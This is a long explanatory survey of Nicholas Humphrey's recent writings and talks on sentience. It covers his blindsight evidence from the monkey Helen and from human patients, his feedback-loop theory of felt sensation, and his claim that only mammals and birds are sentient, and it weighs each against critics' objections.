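# Nicholas Humphrey's essays, talks and interviews on sentience and AI since 2023

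## What does Humphrey mean by sentience, and where has he explained it?

Nicholas Humphrey (born 1943) is a British theoretical psychologist who studies the evolution of consciousness. He began by researching vision in monkeys in the 1960s, and in 1971 he spent some months watching mountain gorillas at Dian Fossey's camp in Rwanda. The gorillas had large brains and an easy life, and they seemed mostly occupied with one another. From this he developed the theory that apes and humans owe their intelligence mainly to the demands of social life. He later worked for many years with the American philosopher Daniel Dennett on a materialist account of consciousness, which explains it entirely by what brains do.

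Humphrey's book *Sentience: The Invention of Consciousness* came out in Britain in 2022 and in the United States in March 2023. Since then he has presented its argument to general audiences in essays, lectures and podcasts, and has changed his mind about parts of it. His claims about animals and machines depend heavily on an unusually narrow meaning of "sentience" and on conclusions he drew from work with a single monkey.

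### Sentience and the wider sense of consciousness

A recent British law treats lobsters and octopuses as sentient, and people speculate about sentience in machines. Humphrey (2025) complains in *Phenomenal consciousness* that they mostly don't explain what they mean by the word. He uses it for phenomenal consciousness, which means having sensations that feel like something, such as the pain of a bee sting, the smell of coffee or the redness of a cherry. Philosophers call these felt qualities qualia. A creature without them is not sentient in his sense, however clever it is.

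Humphrey uses "consciousness" more broadly than "sentience". He takes his definition from John Locke, who in 1689 defined consciousness as "the perception of what passes in a Man's own mind". By this definition, a person is conscious of any mental state she knows she is in, including memories, intentions and beliefs. Most of these states have no particular feel. Humphrey told the host of The Jim Rutt Show in 2025 (*Transcript of EP 311*) that people have a view about what salt on the tongue is like, but none about what it is like to see that a door is shut.

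Humphrey calls this unfelt awareness cognitive consciousness. He accepts global workspace theory as its explanation. According to the theory, the brain displays selected representations in a central workspace, where a central processor can combine them and make decisions for the whole animal. This arrangement makes an animal cleverer, and he thinks artificial intelligence already includes versions of it. Nothing in the theory implies that the contents of the workspace are felt.

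Humphrey treats sentience as a special case of consciousness in Locke's sense. Sensations are among the things that pass in the mind, and a sentient creature is aware of them as it is aware of its thoughts. So in his account every sentient animal is also cognitively conscious, but an animal can be cognitively conscious without being sentient.

That gap explains his long quarrel with the American philosopher Ned Block. In the 1990s Block proposed separating "access consciousness", which covers information a person can use in reasoning, speech and action, from "phenomenal consciousness", which is what an experience is like. He held that phenomenal consciousness could occur without access consciousness. Humphrey thinks this confused the whole field. On The Jim Rutt Show he asked how anyone could know they had experiences to which they had no access, and why such experiences would matter to them.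 By that reasoning, an experience in a machine would not matter if no subject was aware of it. He half regretted having kept the term "phenomenal consciousness", since people now associate it with Block's meaning, and thought "sentience" might serve better, though others have broadened that word's meaning too. He still used "phenomenal consciousness" in the title of a journal paper a few months later.

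Humphrey attributes to Block a stronger claim than Block makes. Block holds that experience can be richer than what a person can report or use at a given moment, not that sensations are generally inaccessible. He often cites an experiment in which people who glimpse a grid of letters for a fraction of a second believe they saw all the letters, yet can name only a few. Humphrey's question is hard to answer for anyone who believes in experiences that never reach the subject in any form, but it is a much weaker objection to the idea that people briefly experience more than they can report or use.

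He also thinks that only sentience matters morally. People may have to care about an animal that feels, but in his view one that is only cognitively conscious has no claim to rights, however interesting it may be to deal with. He believes that felt sensations give an animal the sense of being someone, so that it begins to matter to itself, and that humans who recognise such a self in others come to respect their worth too. Humphrey states this more than he argues for it. Some philosophers would disagree, because they think that frustrating a creature's desires is bad for it whether or not it feels anything. The disagreement has practical consequences for animals such as frogs, since Humphrey doubts that being in pain feels like anything to a frog.

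### Helen

Humphrey began his PhD in 1964 under the Cambridge psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz, who had surgically removed the primary visual cortex of a rhesus monkey named Helen. This area at the back of the brain receives most of the signals from the eyes, and when Humphrey met Helen a year after the operation, she appeared to be completely blind. But mammals have two main pathways from the eye to the brain. An ancient one, which they share with fishes and frogs, ends in a part of the midbrain called the optic tectum, and a newer one runs to the cortex. The operation had disabled only the newer pathway. Since frogs can see with the tectum, Humphrey wondered whether Helen could too.

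While Weiskrantz was away at a conference, Humphrey played with her and gave her a treat whenever she tried to engage with him by sight. Within a few hours she was taking pieces of apple from his hand, and within a week she was reaching out to touch a small flashing light. He went on working with her for seven years. She moved with him from Cambridge to Oxford and back, and he took her on a lead through the fields at Madingley, outside Cambridge, encouraging her to climb trees. He believes these outings helped her sight more than anything in a laboratory could have. Eventually she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor. When he and Dennett showed a film of her to a seminar of psychologists and philosophers, nobody guessed what was wrong with her.

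*New Scientist* put Helen on its cover in 1972 as a blind monkey that "sees everything". Humphrey did not believe this claim, and titled his article inside "Seeing and nothingness". Helen seemed unsure of her ability. If something upset or frightened her, she lost confidence and stumbled about as if in the dark. Weiskrantz and a colleague eventually killed her to examine her brain, while Humphrey stayed away. He told The Jim Rutt Show that he did not think he would do such work again.

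Helen's recovery changed the study of human patients. Doctors had described similar cases among soldiers of the First World War, according to Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind*, but more organised research began only with the monkeys in 1967, and human studies followed from 1973. Weiskrantz worked with a man called DB, who seemed to be blind in half his field of view after surgery on his visual cortex. DB insisted that he saw nothing there, but when Weiskrantz asked him to guess, he correctly guessed an object's position and shape. His success astonished him more than anyone, and he did not regard it as his own doing. Weiskrantz named the capacity blindsight.

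### Sensation and perception

Humphrey, like everybody else, had expected that seeing an object and having a visual experience of it went together, but DB's case persuaded him that they are different things. Humphrey uses "perception" for the representation of facts about the outside world, such as that the apple is red or the rock is hard. He uses "sensation" for the representation of what a stimulus is doing to oneself and how one feels about it, such as that the pain is in my toe and is horrible. A person looking at a tomato normally perceives that it is red and also has a sensation that represents how the light from it is affecting her. On Humphrey's reading, DB still had visual perception but no longer had the sensation that normally accompanies it.

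Humphrey came close to experiencing the reverse case as an undergraduate, when he stood in a bucket of salt water beside his tutor while an electric probe touched his eye, and saw light where there was none. The evaluative side of sensation fits what he found when he stopped working with brain-damaged monkeys and began studying what healthy ones liked. They showed no interest in art or music, but they had strong feelings about colour. In a red room their hair stood on end and they fidgeted and urinated, but they calmed down in a blue one.

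If the brain can take in visual information and act on it without any sensation, as Humphrey argues from the case of DB, then sensation must have some other use, or none. This question has occupied him ever since. He proposes that feedback loops in the brain produce sensation and that sensation gives an animal a sense of self.

The argument is weaker for Helen than for DB, because she could not tell anyone whether she had visual sensations. Humphrey infers that she had none from what humans with the same damage report, and from her loss of nerve when frightened. A monkey with poor but ordinary eyesight might also lose its nerve.

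### Is blindsight only weak vision?

The same doubt arises about people with blindsight. Some philosophers and psychologists think they may be conscious of what is in front of them after all, in a vague way that is hard to describe, as The Conversation's *Blindsight* reports. When a patient is asked whether he sees anything, his answer depends partly on how strong an impression he needs before he calls it seeing. A man with a very faint impression may say no and still do well when he has to choose between two options. On this view, DB had lost most but not all of his visual experience, so his guesses don't show perception without sensation. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) reviews the condition and what it means for theories of consciousness. Whether blindsight is unconscious perception or degraded vision remains disputed.

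Humphrey concedes in his 2025 reply that blindsight may well be conscious in the cognitive sense, but he thinks it lacks sentience. The idea had only recently occurred to him, and it prompted him to go back to his old films of Helen. In one she comes to an obstacle, stops, leans left, leans right, and then goes left. In another she stares at a peanut just out of reach, prepares to stretch out her arm and holds back. He argues that she was choosing, and that she could have chosen only between alternatives she was aware of. A few seconds of hesitation is weak evidence for this, because two competing impulses to move could make an animal hesitate even if it were aware of neither.

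If Helen knew what she was seeing, it is odd that human patients usually deny any such knowledge. Humphrey's explanation is that almost all of them have damage on only one side of the brain, so normal vision in the other half of the visual field dominates and may prevent them from noticing what they still know about the blind half.

The patient TN is a test of this, because two strokes destroyed his visual cortex on both sides and did relatively little other harm. Humphrey examined him at the invitation of the neuropsychologist Bea de Gelder. TN maintained that he had no visual sensations anywhere. Yet he could walk through a room full of obstacles, recognise facial expressions and name the colours of objects, and unlike earlier patients he commented on what was in front of him without prompting. Humphrey also cites Takashi Isa and colleagues, who found that monkeys with blindsight can use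 what they see in working memory and in learning associations.

TN's case makes it hard to maintain that blindsight is always guessing. It does less to settle the dispute with those who think blindsight is weak vision. They can agree that he is conscious of what he sees but doubt his claim that he has no sensation of it, because the evidence for that is still the patient's report, which they doubted in the first place.

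In the 1990s, to illustrate access consciousness on its own, Block imagined a "superblindsighter", a person who knows what is in his blind field without guessing and without any visual experience. TN, as Humphrey describes him, is close to being one. Humphrey rejects one half of Block's division, experience without access, but his account of blindsight now relies on the other half, access without experience.

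He suggests that newborn babies also begin life with something like blindsight, because their visual cortex is immature and continues to acquire its insulating myelin for the first six months. He leaves open whether the same might be true of pain. But an immature cortex is very different from an absent one, and the study he quotes also found that the primary visual cortex is more developed at birth than the other visual areas.

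### The essays, talks and interviews

Humphrey's best-known short account of the theory is *Seeing and somethingness* (Humphrey, 2022), which the online magazine Aeon published on 3 October 2022, before the American edition of the book came out. The essay moves from blindsight to the nature of sensation, then to the self, animals, and finally machines and extraterrestrials. Several of its sentences reappear almost unchanged in the 2025 journal paper.

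In March 2023 The New Yorker ran "Nicholas Humphrey's Beautiful Theory of Mind", a profile by Nick Romeo that also covers Humphrey's life. Romeo reported it from Greece, where the two men visited a cave that some early archaeologists had connected with Plato's allegory. The blog post *What makes life worth living* (2023) reproduces the magazine's introduction to the profile, in which Romeo sums up the theory: "If perceptions make life possible, sensations make it worth living."

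On 21 June 2023 Humphrey gave a lecture at the Royal Institution in London, which described it as the first full presentation of his theory. The recording, *How did consciousness evolve?*, is the most convenient introduction for people who would rather watch than read, and Humphrey has said that the evolutionary story is hard to follow without pictures. Dennett recommended the recording that September as by far Humphrey's best version of the theory. It lasts fifty minutes, with more than six on blindsight and less than three on machines.

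The broadcasts of that period mostly present the same ideas to different audiences. Humphrey recorded an interview with the series Closer To Truth in 2023, and in January 2024 he checked the written summary of his views that accompanies it, *Humphrey’s Mental Representations and Brain Attractors*. The summary is useful because it is a short statement by someone else that he accepted as accurate, including the remark that the sense of self may be "fake news" in some respects. In *Sentience*, a talk he recorded for the Next Big Idea Club, he reduces the book to five points. He also gave a radio interview in New Zealand, RNZ's *We feel therefore we are*, whose title echoes a line in the Aeon essay.

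From 2024, more of Humphrey's public work is about artificial intelligence. That year he appeared on the London Futurists podcast and gave a lecture in Montreal on machines. In July 2025 he spoke at a conference on AI and sentience in Heraklion, Crete. Two weeks later, on The Jim Rutt Show, he recalled that the participants had spent the first day trying to agree on what they were talking about. That ninety-minute conversation covers his personal history more fully than the other interviews, and it includes the complaint about Block.

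Humphrey's journal paper of 13 November 2025, in a Royal Society theme issue on the evolutionary functions of consciousness, adds the most to the theory itself. In it, he works out where cognitive consciousness fits and reinterprets Helen. In the Rutt interview a few months earlier, he had still described her sight as unconscious or insensate, as though the two words meant the same.

Three further pieces appeared in 2026 before Humphrey's next book, *Why is the World so Beautiful?*, which was due in October. In February he discussed observation with Zan Boag in New Philosopher's *Observation is all we have*. By April Aeon had published his essay on consciousness and the soul. In a passage copied out by the forum contributor Magical Realist (2026), he describes sensation as "always a self-portrait", a report on the person who is sensing and not on the world. In the third piece, an interview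 related to the book's subject titled *Our search for beauty is what makes us human*, he argues that beauty is a kind of rhyme, a pattern of likenesses that people are built to look for. He also called blindsight one of the most important findings in the study of consciousness.

The latest item is a debate with the South African neuroscientist Mark Solms on whether anyone can, or should, make AI sentient, which the company Conscium scheduled for 3 November 2026. According to Conscium's *Can We Make AIs Sentient*, both men put feeling before thinking, but Solms locates its source in the brainstem and Humphrey in the cortex. Blindsight seems to favour Humphrey, since Helen's midbrain kept working after she had, he believes, lost her visual sensations. But blindsight is evidence about vision, and the feelings that interest Solms start from the body's needs.

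## How does he think feeling arises, and what is it for?

Humphrey builds his theory by what he calls forward engineering. He starts with an animal that feels nothing and looks for a series of small changes, each useful at the time, that could have given its descendants sensations like ours. Most theorists instead start with human sensations and try to work out what they consist of. Humphrey admits that his sequence is "something of a try-on" and can be only partly right. He offers it as proof that a materialist explanation is possible, which is much easier to show than that evolution took this route.

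### From reaction to sensation

Humphrey's story starts with an amoeba-like animal floating in an ancient sea. Light falls on it, chemicals stick to it and pressure waves push against it. Some of this is good for the animal and some is bad, so natural selection favours animals that respond suitably to each stimulus. The animal wriggles at the spot where the stimulus lands, in one way for red light and another for salt. Humphrey calls these responses "sentition", a blend of sensation and volition. Each wriggle already expresses what the stimulus means for the animal's welfare, but the animal keeps no record of it, even after a central nervous system takes over the wriggling.

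As its life becomes more complicated, the animal would benefit from representing what is happening to it, so that it can plan. It can get this information from its own reaction. A nervous system that sends a command to the muscles can keep a copy, called an efference copy, and the animal can use this copy to work out what it is responding to. If it is wriggling the way it does in response to salt, there must be salt on it. Humphrey thinks this was the forerunner of sensation, though it did not yet have any special felt quality.

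In Humphrey's account, it eventually no longer helps the animal to recoil whenever red light falls on it, but the animal still needs to register that the light is there and is menacing. He proposes that the commands for the reaction stopped producing movement and went instead to the brain's internal map of the body, where signals from the sense organs arrive. The animal now reacts only virtually. Humphrey calls this step privatization, a term he had already used in the title of a book chapter, *The Privatization of Sensation* (Humphrey, 2000).

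As a side effect of privatization, the commands now arrived in the part of the brain that had set them off, where they could set off more commands. Humphrey thinks this feedback loop made felt sensation possible. Activity in the loop outlasts the stimulus, which might be why the present moment seems to have some thickness. It can also settle into an attractor, a stable pattern that keeps recreating itself. Small changes to the circuit could then alter the pattern dramatically and give natural selection many variations to act on. In the line that led to humans, the result was a pattern that the brain interprets as a sensation with qualia.

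Humphrey calls this self-made pattern the ipsundrum, a name he explained on The Jim Rutt Show. The psychologist Richard Gregory had built a wooden object that looks like an impossible triangle from exactly the right place. Humphrey named it the Gregundrum, from Gregory and conundrum. An ipsundrum, from the Latin *ipse*, is a conundrum that a person creates for himself. Humphrey conceded that the word had not caught on, and his 2025 paper doesn't use it.

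In his popular versions, Humphrey passes quickly over the most difficult step. In the Royal Institution lecture, he spends five and a half minutes on how natural selection led to sensations and two and a half on how these became conscious in the human brain. In the passage from his 2026 Aeon essay that Magical Realist copied out, he calls the internal response to red light "redding" and says that the brain's monitoring of it is the conscious sensation. According to the journal paper, monitoring alone would give an animal only the unfelt forerunner of sensation, and the attractor is needed to make it felt.

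### Why a delay makes a loop complicated

Humphrey gives a mathematical reason for expecting so much from a loop. If the way the loop transmits a signal depends on what happened the previous time round, a delay differential equation describes it, and such equations can have very complicated solutions. He does not work through the mathematics.

An ordinary differential equation gives the rate at which something changes from its present value. The temperature of a cup of coffee in a cool room fixes how fast it cools, so one number is enough to predict its whole future. With only one quantity and a fixed rule, the value can settle down or run away, but it cannot even go up and down in a regular cycle. In a delay differential equation the rate also depends on an earlier value:

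dx/dt = f(x(t), x(t − τ))

Here x is the activity in the loop and τ is the time a signal takes to go round it. To predict what happens next, you need every value of x over the last interval τ. Those values form a curve, and it takes infinitely many numbers to specify a curve. A loop that carries a single signal can therefore behave like a system with many variables.

The simplest effect of delayed feedback is overshooting in both directions, as people do when adjusting a shower that responds slowly to the tap. In 1977 Michael Mackey and Leon Glass published a delay equation for the production of blood cells that shows more complex effects. With a short delay, the number of cells settles at a steady level. With a longer delay, it rises and falls in a cycle, and with a still longer one it fluctuates chaotically, even though the equation has only one variable.

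Humphrey wants this kind of variety because the redness of red and the taste of salt would each need their own pattern. He overstates it slightly when he speaks of attractors with a potentially infinite number of dimensions. A delayed loop's possible starting states form a space with infinitely many dimensions, but the pattern it settles into normally has a finite number, often only a few. Complex patterns also arise easily, even in a fluctuating blood count, which nobody supposes feels like anything, so an intricate attractor cannot be enough for feeling.

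Humphrey believes that the faster nerves of warm-blooded animals shortened the delay in the loop and so made the loop more likely to start up. In the Mackey–Glass equation, though, a shorter delay makes the pattern simpler.

### All or nothing

Humphrey thinks an animal either has sentience or lacks it. On The Jim Rutt Show he compared feedback loops in the brain to a microphone placed too near a loudspeaker. The microphone picks up the sound from the speaker, the amplifier boosts it, and the louder sound enters the microphone again. Either nothing much happens or the system suddenly starts to howl and continues until somebody breaks the circuit.

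The change is abrupt because a small difference in amplification compounds with each trip round the loop. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Humphrey's, that each trip multiplies the signal by 0.9. After 20 trips only about 12% of it is left, and it soon dies away. If each trip multiplies it by 1.1 instead, the signal is nearly seven times its original size after 20 trips, and it keeps growing until the equipment reaches its maximum volume. Humphrey supposes that a small change in our ancestors' brains had a similar effect, so sentience could have arrived within a few hundred generations.

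This is a reasonable argument for a threshold, but it does not show that everything above the threshold is alike. In any real loop, something stops the signal from growing forever. Suppose each trip around the loop multiplies a signal of size x by a gain g and then divides it by 1 + x², which holds large signals back. The signal dies out if g is below 1 and settles at √(g − 1) if g is above 1. That is 0.1 for a gain of 1.01, 0.5 for a gain of 1.25 and 1 for a gain of 2. The threshold is sharp, yet the signal in a loop that has only just crossed it is very faint. In other loops, the signal jumps to a high level as soon as the threshold is crossed. Humphrey can rule out faint sentience only if the brain's loops are of this second kind, and he gives no evidence that they are.

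Sentience might also come in parts. By his own account, Helen lost only her visual sensations, so an animal could presumably have sensations of touch but not of sight.

In his 2025 paper, Humphrey accepts that sentient species may possess phenomenal consciousness "to varying degrees", but insists on a categorical line between them and the rest. Riadh Abed and Paul St John-Smith (2023), two psychiatrists who reviewed his book for the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, understood him the same way. Humphrey denies that sentience fades out gradually down through the animal kingdom.

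Dennett believed roughly that. He thought consciousness consisted of many separate abilities, such as noticing, remembering, reacting and reporting. An animal could have some of them without the others, and could have any of them in a crude form. He argued that there is no single extra thing that a brain either has or lacks, and no place or moment in the brain at which everything comes together and becomes conscious.

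Dennett distrusted sharp lines in evolution generally. He liked an argument from the philosopher David Sanford that there have never been any mammals, because every mammal has a mammal for a mother and there has been only a finite number of mammals. The mistake is to insist on a first mammal, since reptile-like animals became mammals by steps too small for any one of them to mark the change.

Humphrey replies that, in his own experience, consciousness seems to cut out completely when he falls asleep, and colours and sounds come back more or less together when he wakes. He adds that language shows evolution can produce something with no real equivalent in other animals. But waking up is poor evidence, because a half-awake person is badly placed to notice what is missing, and many people describe coming round from an anaesthetic as gradual. Dennett would also have had little objection to a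 change that took a few hundred generations, since no parent need have differed greatly from its offspring. The two men disagreed more deeply about whether sentience depends on one special mechanism, which could be switched on, or is a collection of abilities with no single switch.

### What sentience is for

If blindsight is what Humphrey thinks it is, an animal can avoid obstacles and find food without feeling anything. The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded that consciousness was among the "chronically unemployed", because as far as anyone knew, minds could do everything they do without it. Humphrey answers by imagining that all our senses worked like blindsight, and says that we ourselves would then be missing. He infers from the way DB disowned his sight that someone with no felt sensations of any kind would have no sense of self, which he calls the phenomenal self.

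He finds a similar case in H.D., a woman who became depressed after treatment for her blindness. In a passage of *Sentience* quoted on MetaFilter, he guesses that her new sight seemed worthless because it had no phenomenal quality and so did not feel like hers. He also cites David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that whenever he looked for himself he found only some particular perception, of heat or cold, love or hatred. Hume added that in sound sleep he might truly be said not to exist. Humphrey criticizes Buddhist attempts to let go of the self, and told New Philosopher that selflessness was an absurd ambition and a denial of existence.

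Hume himself, however, concluded that the self was nothing more than a bundle of perceptions. The evidence from blindsight has also become harder to reconcile with Humphrey's account. If, as he now argues, normal vision on one side can hide what a patient knows about the other, DB may have disowned his sight for that reason and not because it lacked sensation. And if felt quality makes sight one's own, TN should be more estranged from his than anyone, yet he talks unprompted about what he sees.

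Humphrey also claims that sentience makes life feel worth living, which Bridging the Gaps' *Sentience Book Reviewed* presents as the book's central argument. He argues that sensations seem so unlike anything physical that people come to believe they exist outside nature and have a special importance. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said that this belief is a myth, but that it is why we get up in the morning. In his 2026 Aeon essay, he similarly writes that the mystery that torments philosophers is a source of pride for nearly everyone else.

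The idea that feeling gives an animal a reason to live suits humans better than mice. Humphrey thinks frogs eat and escape danger without feeling anything, so an animal does not need to find life worthwhile to stay alive. A reason to go on living helps only a creature that might otherwise give up, and Humphrey's work on suicide suggests that humans might. He admits that explaining the origins of consciousness calls for some "clever footwork", because consciousness cannot have had this role at first.

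The third benefit is social, and the idea goes back to his months with the gorillas. Another animal's brain is about the hardest thing to predict, yet people read one another fairly easily. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 302*, Humphrey says they do this by using themselves as a model, since one must know what it is like to be oneself before one can imagine what it is like to be someone else. Once an animal has a phenomenal self, it can credit others with selves too and work out what they are feeling, which gives it a theory of mind. He says that humans live in a "soul niche" much as trout live in rivers, in an environment of individuals who take each other to be conscious. In the New Philosopher interview he goes further and says that the demands of social life drove the evolution of sentience.

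Abed and St John-Smith also consider mind-reading the main selective advantage, and it is the most plausible of the three. Natural selection could have favoured it in any animal whose success depended on dealing with its companions. Humphrey concedes, however, that something without sentience might develop a theory of mind by another route. His evolutionary history could still be right, since evolution often finds only one of several possible solutions. But to predict what another animal will do when it is in pain, an animal needs some internal stand-in for pain, and Humphrey still has to explain why that stand-in must be felt.

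### From illusion to art

Humphrey used to say that qualia were an illusion. In 2008 he argued that if consciousness is a trick, it makes no more sense to explain the existence of qualia than that of the impossible triangle. He thought scientists should explain how the trick works and why we fall for it. Dennett took up the idea enthusiastically, and Keith Frankish later developed illusionism into a distinct philosophical position, which holds that consciousness only seems to have special felt properties.

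By 2015 Humphrey preferred to describe consciousness as art rather than illusion. In *Think of Consciousness as Art Created by the Brain* (Humphrey, 2015), he discussed the philosopher Mary Midgley, who pinched herself when told that she was an illusion. He thought she objected because the word implied that she was some kind of mistake. He suggested in Scientific American that when a person sees red or tastes a lemon, the brain may be making something like a cubist painting, which presents the facts artistically without necessarily getting them wrong. The following year, in a paper titled "Redder than red", he called his view "phenomenal surrealism". He likes to quote Picasso's remark that his sculpture of a goat was more like a goat than a real goat is.

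The change is partly tactical. Humphrey told Jim Rutt that people hear "illusion" as a denial that consciousness exists, a charge Dennett faced for decades. But Humphrey also changed his view of sensation itself. On his later view, someone in pain receives valid information about what is happening to her and how she feels about it, and her brain adds a kind of commentary. She is not misinformed about anything, whereas someone looking at Gregory's object has a false belief about its shape.

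The mechanism is the same in both versions, and the brain contains nothing red or painful. Humphrey compares sensation to *Moby-Dick*, whose printed words are neither white nor whale-like, though a reader gets a story about a white whale from them. Brain activity is like the text, and the felt quality appears only when the brain interprets it. Frankish could accept nearly all of this. The social benefits are also the same. According to Closer To Truth's *Humphrey’s Magical Compelling User Illusion*, which summarises the earlier theory, the illusion leads people to treat others as beings with inner lives and encourages religious belief.

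Humphrey no longer thinks that people are wrong about their sensations, but he still thinks they are wrong to conclude that they stand outside the material world.

### Does the mechanism explain feeling?

No one has yet observed an ipsundrum, the attractor state Humphrey proposes, in a living brain. He acknowledged this on The Jim Rutt Show, saying that his theorizing loses touch with reality at this point. Feedback connections are common in the cortex, so loops do exist there, but he would need to find one that begins as an internal bodily response, settles into a distinctive pattern for each kind of sensation, and stops when the sensation stops. His account is not specific enough to predict where in the brain such a loop would be or what the pattern for red would be.

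Humphrey's use of attractors is also in tension with his comparison of brain activity to a novel. He criticises researchers who assume that brain activity must share the properties of the experience it produces, yet he was drawn to attractors because he thought them strange enough to account for the mysteries of consciousness. If the brain reads its activity as a person reads a book, a simple pattern could represent something rich and mysterious, just as plain prose can describe a strange whale. The experience would then depend mostly on how the brain reads the pattern, and Humphrey says much less about that than about the pattern itself.

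The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad wrote *Pondering “consciousness”* (2025) with ChatGPT three days after Humphrey's paper appeared. He complains that Humphrey describes what feeling does for an animal and links it to a proposed mechanism, but doesn't explain how efference copies come to be felt. Things could "matter" to an animal in a functional sense, as fuel matters to an engine, without the animal feeling anything. Humphrey does say that efference copies are unfelt at first and that the attractor makes them felt, but Harnad could still ask how the attractor does this.

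Harnad makes this charge against almost every paper in the journal issue, and it is hard to imagine a mechanism that would satisfy him. Humphrey could answer that the hard problem of consciousness is "the wrong problem", a view Closer To Truth attributes to him. He thinks science has to explain why the brain represents stimulation as having felt qualities, and that nothing is then left to explain. An illusionist, who holds that qualia only seem to exist, can easily say this. It is harder for Humphrey, who has given up that claim and now insists that feelings are real and even have a metaphysical status of their own, so he needs to explain more fully what they are.

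*Leonardo*'s review of the book makes a related complaint, that Humphrey promises to say what sensations are objectively about but mostly conveys what consciousness feels like. Alex Gomez-Marin also reviewed the book, for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The bookseller Schweitzer Online quotes him calling Humphrey "a fine thinker and a lucid writer", but this praise doesn't endorse the mechanism Humphrey proposes.

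Abed and St John-Smith are much warmer. They welcome the book as an antidote to panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout nature, and they praise Humphrey for asking what sentience is for, a question they think philosophers neglect. But they say he has not solved the hard problem, because he still has to explain how brute matter gives rise to experience. They credit him with identifying the building blocks of a phenomenal self and a plausible order in which evolution might have assembled them. They also think his model makes testable predictions about animal behaviour, including which species play and which masturbate.

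## Which animals does he think are sentient?

Humphrey thinks that mammals and birds are sentient and that probably no other animals are. This excludes fish, frogs, lizards, octopuses, crabs and insects, and so most animals on Earth. His confidence seems to vary with his audience. In his talk for the Next Big Idea Club, he says we can be sure of elephants, dogs and parrots, while earthworms, ants and lobsters have "not a chance". In the 2025 paper, he only suspects that sentience may have arrived with warm-blooded animals about 200 million years ago. He calls the boundary a hunch and accepts that none of his evidence can settle the matter. The Royal Institution, in its notes to his 2023 lecture, calls his opinion controversial and contrary to broad scientific opinion.

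Humphrey thinks sentience is all or nothing, and he is surer that there is a boundary than about where it lies. He first divides animals into three classes in *Как эволюционировало чувствование* (Humphrey, 2024), the Russian text of a lecture he gave in Dharamsala, India, in 2023. Worms and jellyfish are unconscious, bees and octopuses are cognitively conscious but not sentient, and parrots, dogs and humans are both. The 2025 paper puts frogs in the second class.

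### From a monkey to a frog

Humphrey thinks an animal can be sentient only if its brain can produce felt sensations and its way of life makes a stronger sense of self useful. His evidence about the brain comes largely from Helen, the monkey with blindsight. A bullfrog catches ants using the same midbrain pathway that Helen used to find peanuts, and Humphrey shows films of the two side by side. He concludes that if seeing felt like nothing to Helen, it feels like nothing to the frog. He thinks the same is probably true of the frog's taste, hearing and pain.

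Readers discussed this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in the comments on *Only mammals and birds are sentient, according to neuroscientist Nick Humphrey’s theory*, a summary of the book. One of them found blindsight important evidence against conscious vision in frogs, but saw ways the comparison could fail. The cortex may have taken over functions that the midbrain still performs in a frog. Or the midbrain may have lost its connection to the global workspace in mammals, while a frog's midbrain still has one. Helen's mammalian brain was missing a part, whereas a frog's brain is complete. The inference from sight to pain is even weaker, because pain uses different pathways.

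Birds make the anatomical argument harder to apply, since their brains are organised differently from ours. In *Conscious birds*, Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025) find growing evidence that birds have sensory awareness and self-awareness. They also think bird brains seem to fit two theories of consciousness, global workspace theory and recurrent processing theory, which emphasises feedback between brain areas. They do not draw a strong conclusion. For Humphrey, a global workspace would show only cognitive consciousness, though the feedback is closer to what his theory requires. If birds can feel without a mammal's cortex, the lack of one cannot by itself rule out sentience in a fish or an octopus.

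### Does a warm brain help?

Humphrey thinks birds and mammals became sentient because they keep their bodies at a constant high temperature. Staying warm takes a lot of energy. In an excerpt from the book, he says that a human must eat nearly fifty times as often as a boa constrictor of the same size. He believes the main benefit was freedom. A lizard slows down when the sun goes behind a cloud, while a warm-blooded animal can feed, travel and socialise by day or night and in any season. Humphrey imagines that as these animals' bodies became more independent, their sense of self did too. He offers no evidence for this step, and few people would take an eel's migration across an ocean to breed as a sign that it has a strong sense of self.

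Warmth also speeds up the brain. Nerves conduct signals faster, and nerve cells have a shorter refractory period, the pause before they can fire again. Humphrey thinks both changes helped start the feedback loops behind sensation.

He has given three figures for how much warmth speeds up nerve conduction. On The Jim Rutt Show he said that nerves conduct about four times faster at 37°C than at 12°C. For a rise from 15°C to 37°C, the book gives "more than doubled" and the 2025 paper "nearly tripled", although both use an increase of about 5% per degree. The book's figure seems to come from adding 5% of the original speed 22 times, which gives 2.1 times that speed, and the paper's from compounding the increase, which gives 1.05²², or 2.9.

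Physiologists usually express such effects as the factor by which speed rises for every 10°C. If 25 degrees of warming makes nerves four times faster, the factor is 4^(10/25), or about 1.7. Measured values are somewhat lower:

| Source of the figure | Temperature range | Speed-up per 10°C | Implied speed-up from 12°C to 37°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humphrey's interview figure | 12–37°C | 1.7 | 4 |
| Humphrey's 5% per degree, compounded | 15–37°C | 1.6 | 3.4 |
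| Crab nerve fibres | 5–25°C | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Rat tail nerves | 16–40°C | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The crab measurements come from DeMaegd and Stein (2020), *Temperature-robust activity patterns arise from coordinated axonal Sodium channel properties*, which tested three kinds of nerve fibre that control a crab's stomach. The rat figure comes from *Effect of temperature on sensory and motor conduction of the rat tail*, a study of ten adult rats. Its speeds for the fastest fibres, 19.7 metres per second at the coldest temperature and 47.7 at the warmest, imply a slightly higher factor of about 1.4. Humphrey's fourfold increase is therefore probably too high, but a brain that conducts signals two or three times faster is still very different from a cold one.

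It is much less clear why a faster brain should feel anything. The time a signal takes to go round a loop depends on the loop's length as well as the signal's speed, so by this measure a bee is better placed to be sentient than an elephant. If, for illustration, nerves conduct at 1 metre per second in a cold animal and 4 metres per second in a warm one, a signal needs 1 millisecond to go round a 1-millimetre loop in the cold animal's small brain, but 10 milliseconds to go round a 4-centimetre loop in the warm animal's large one.

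The two effects of warmth that Humphrey relies on also tend to cancel out. Suppose a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go round a loop, and the cell where it started needs 12 milliseconds to recover. The signal comes back before the cell has recovered, and dies out. If warming doubles the signal's speed and halves the recovery time, the signal takes 5 milliseconds and the cell needs 6, so the signal still comes back too early. Humphrey says the two quantities change by roughly the same percentage, so warming alone would not fix a loop that fails for this reason.

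He adds that a high fever can cause epileptic seizures, which suggests that heat encourages feedback in the brain. But seizures often cause a loss of consciousness. And many lizards bask until they are about as warm as a mammal, yet Humphrey does not suppose that they begin to feel when they warm up.

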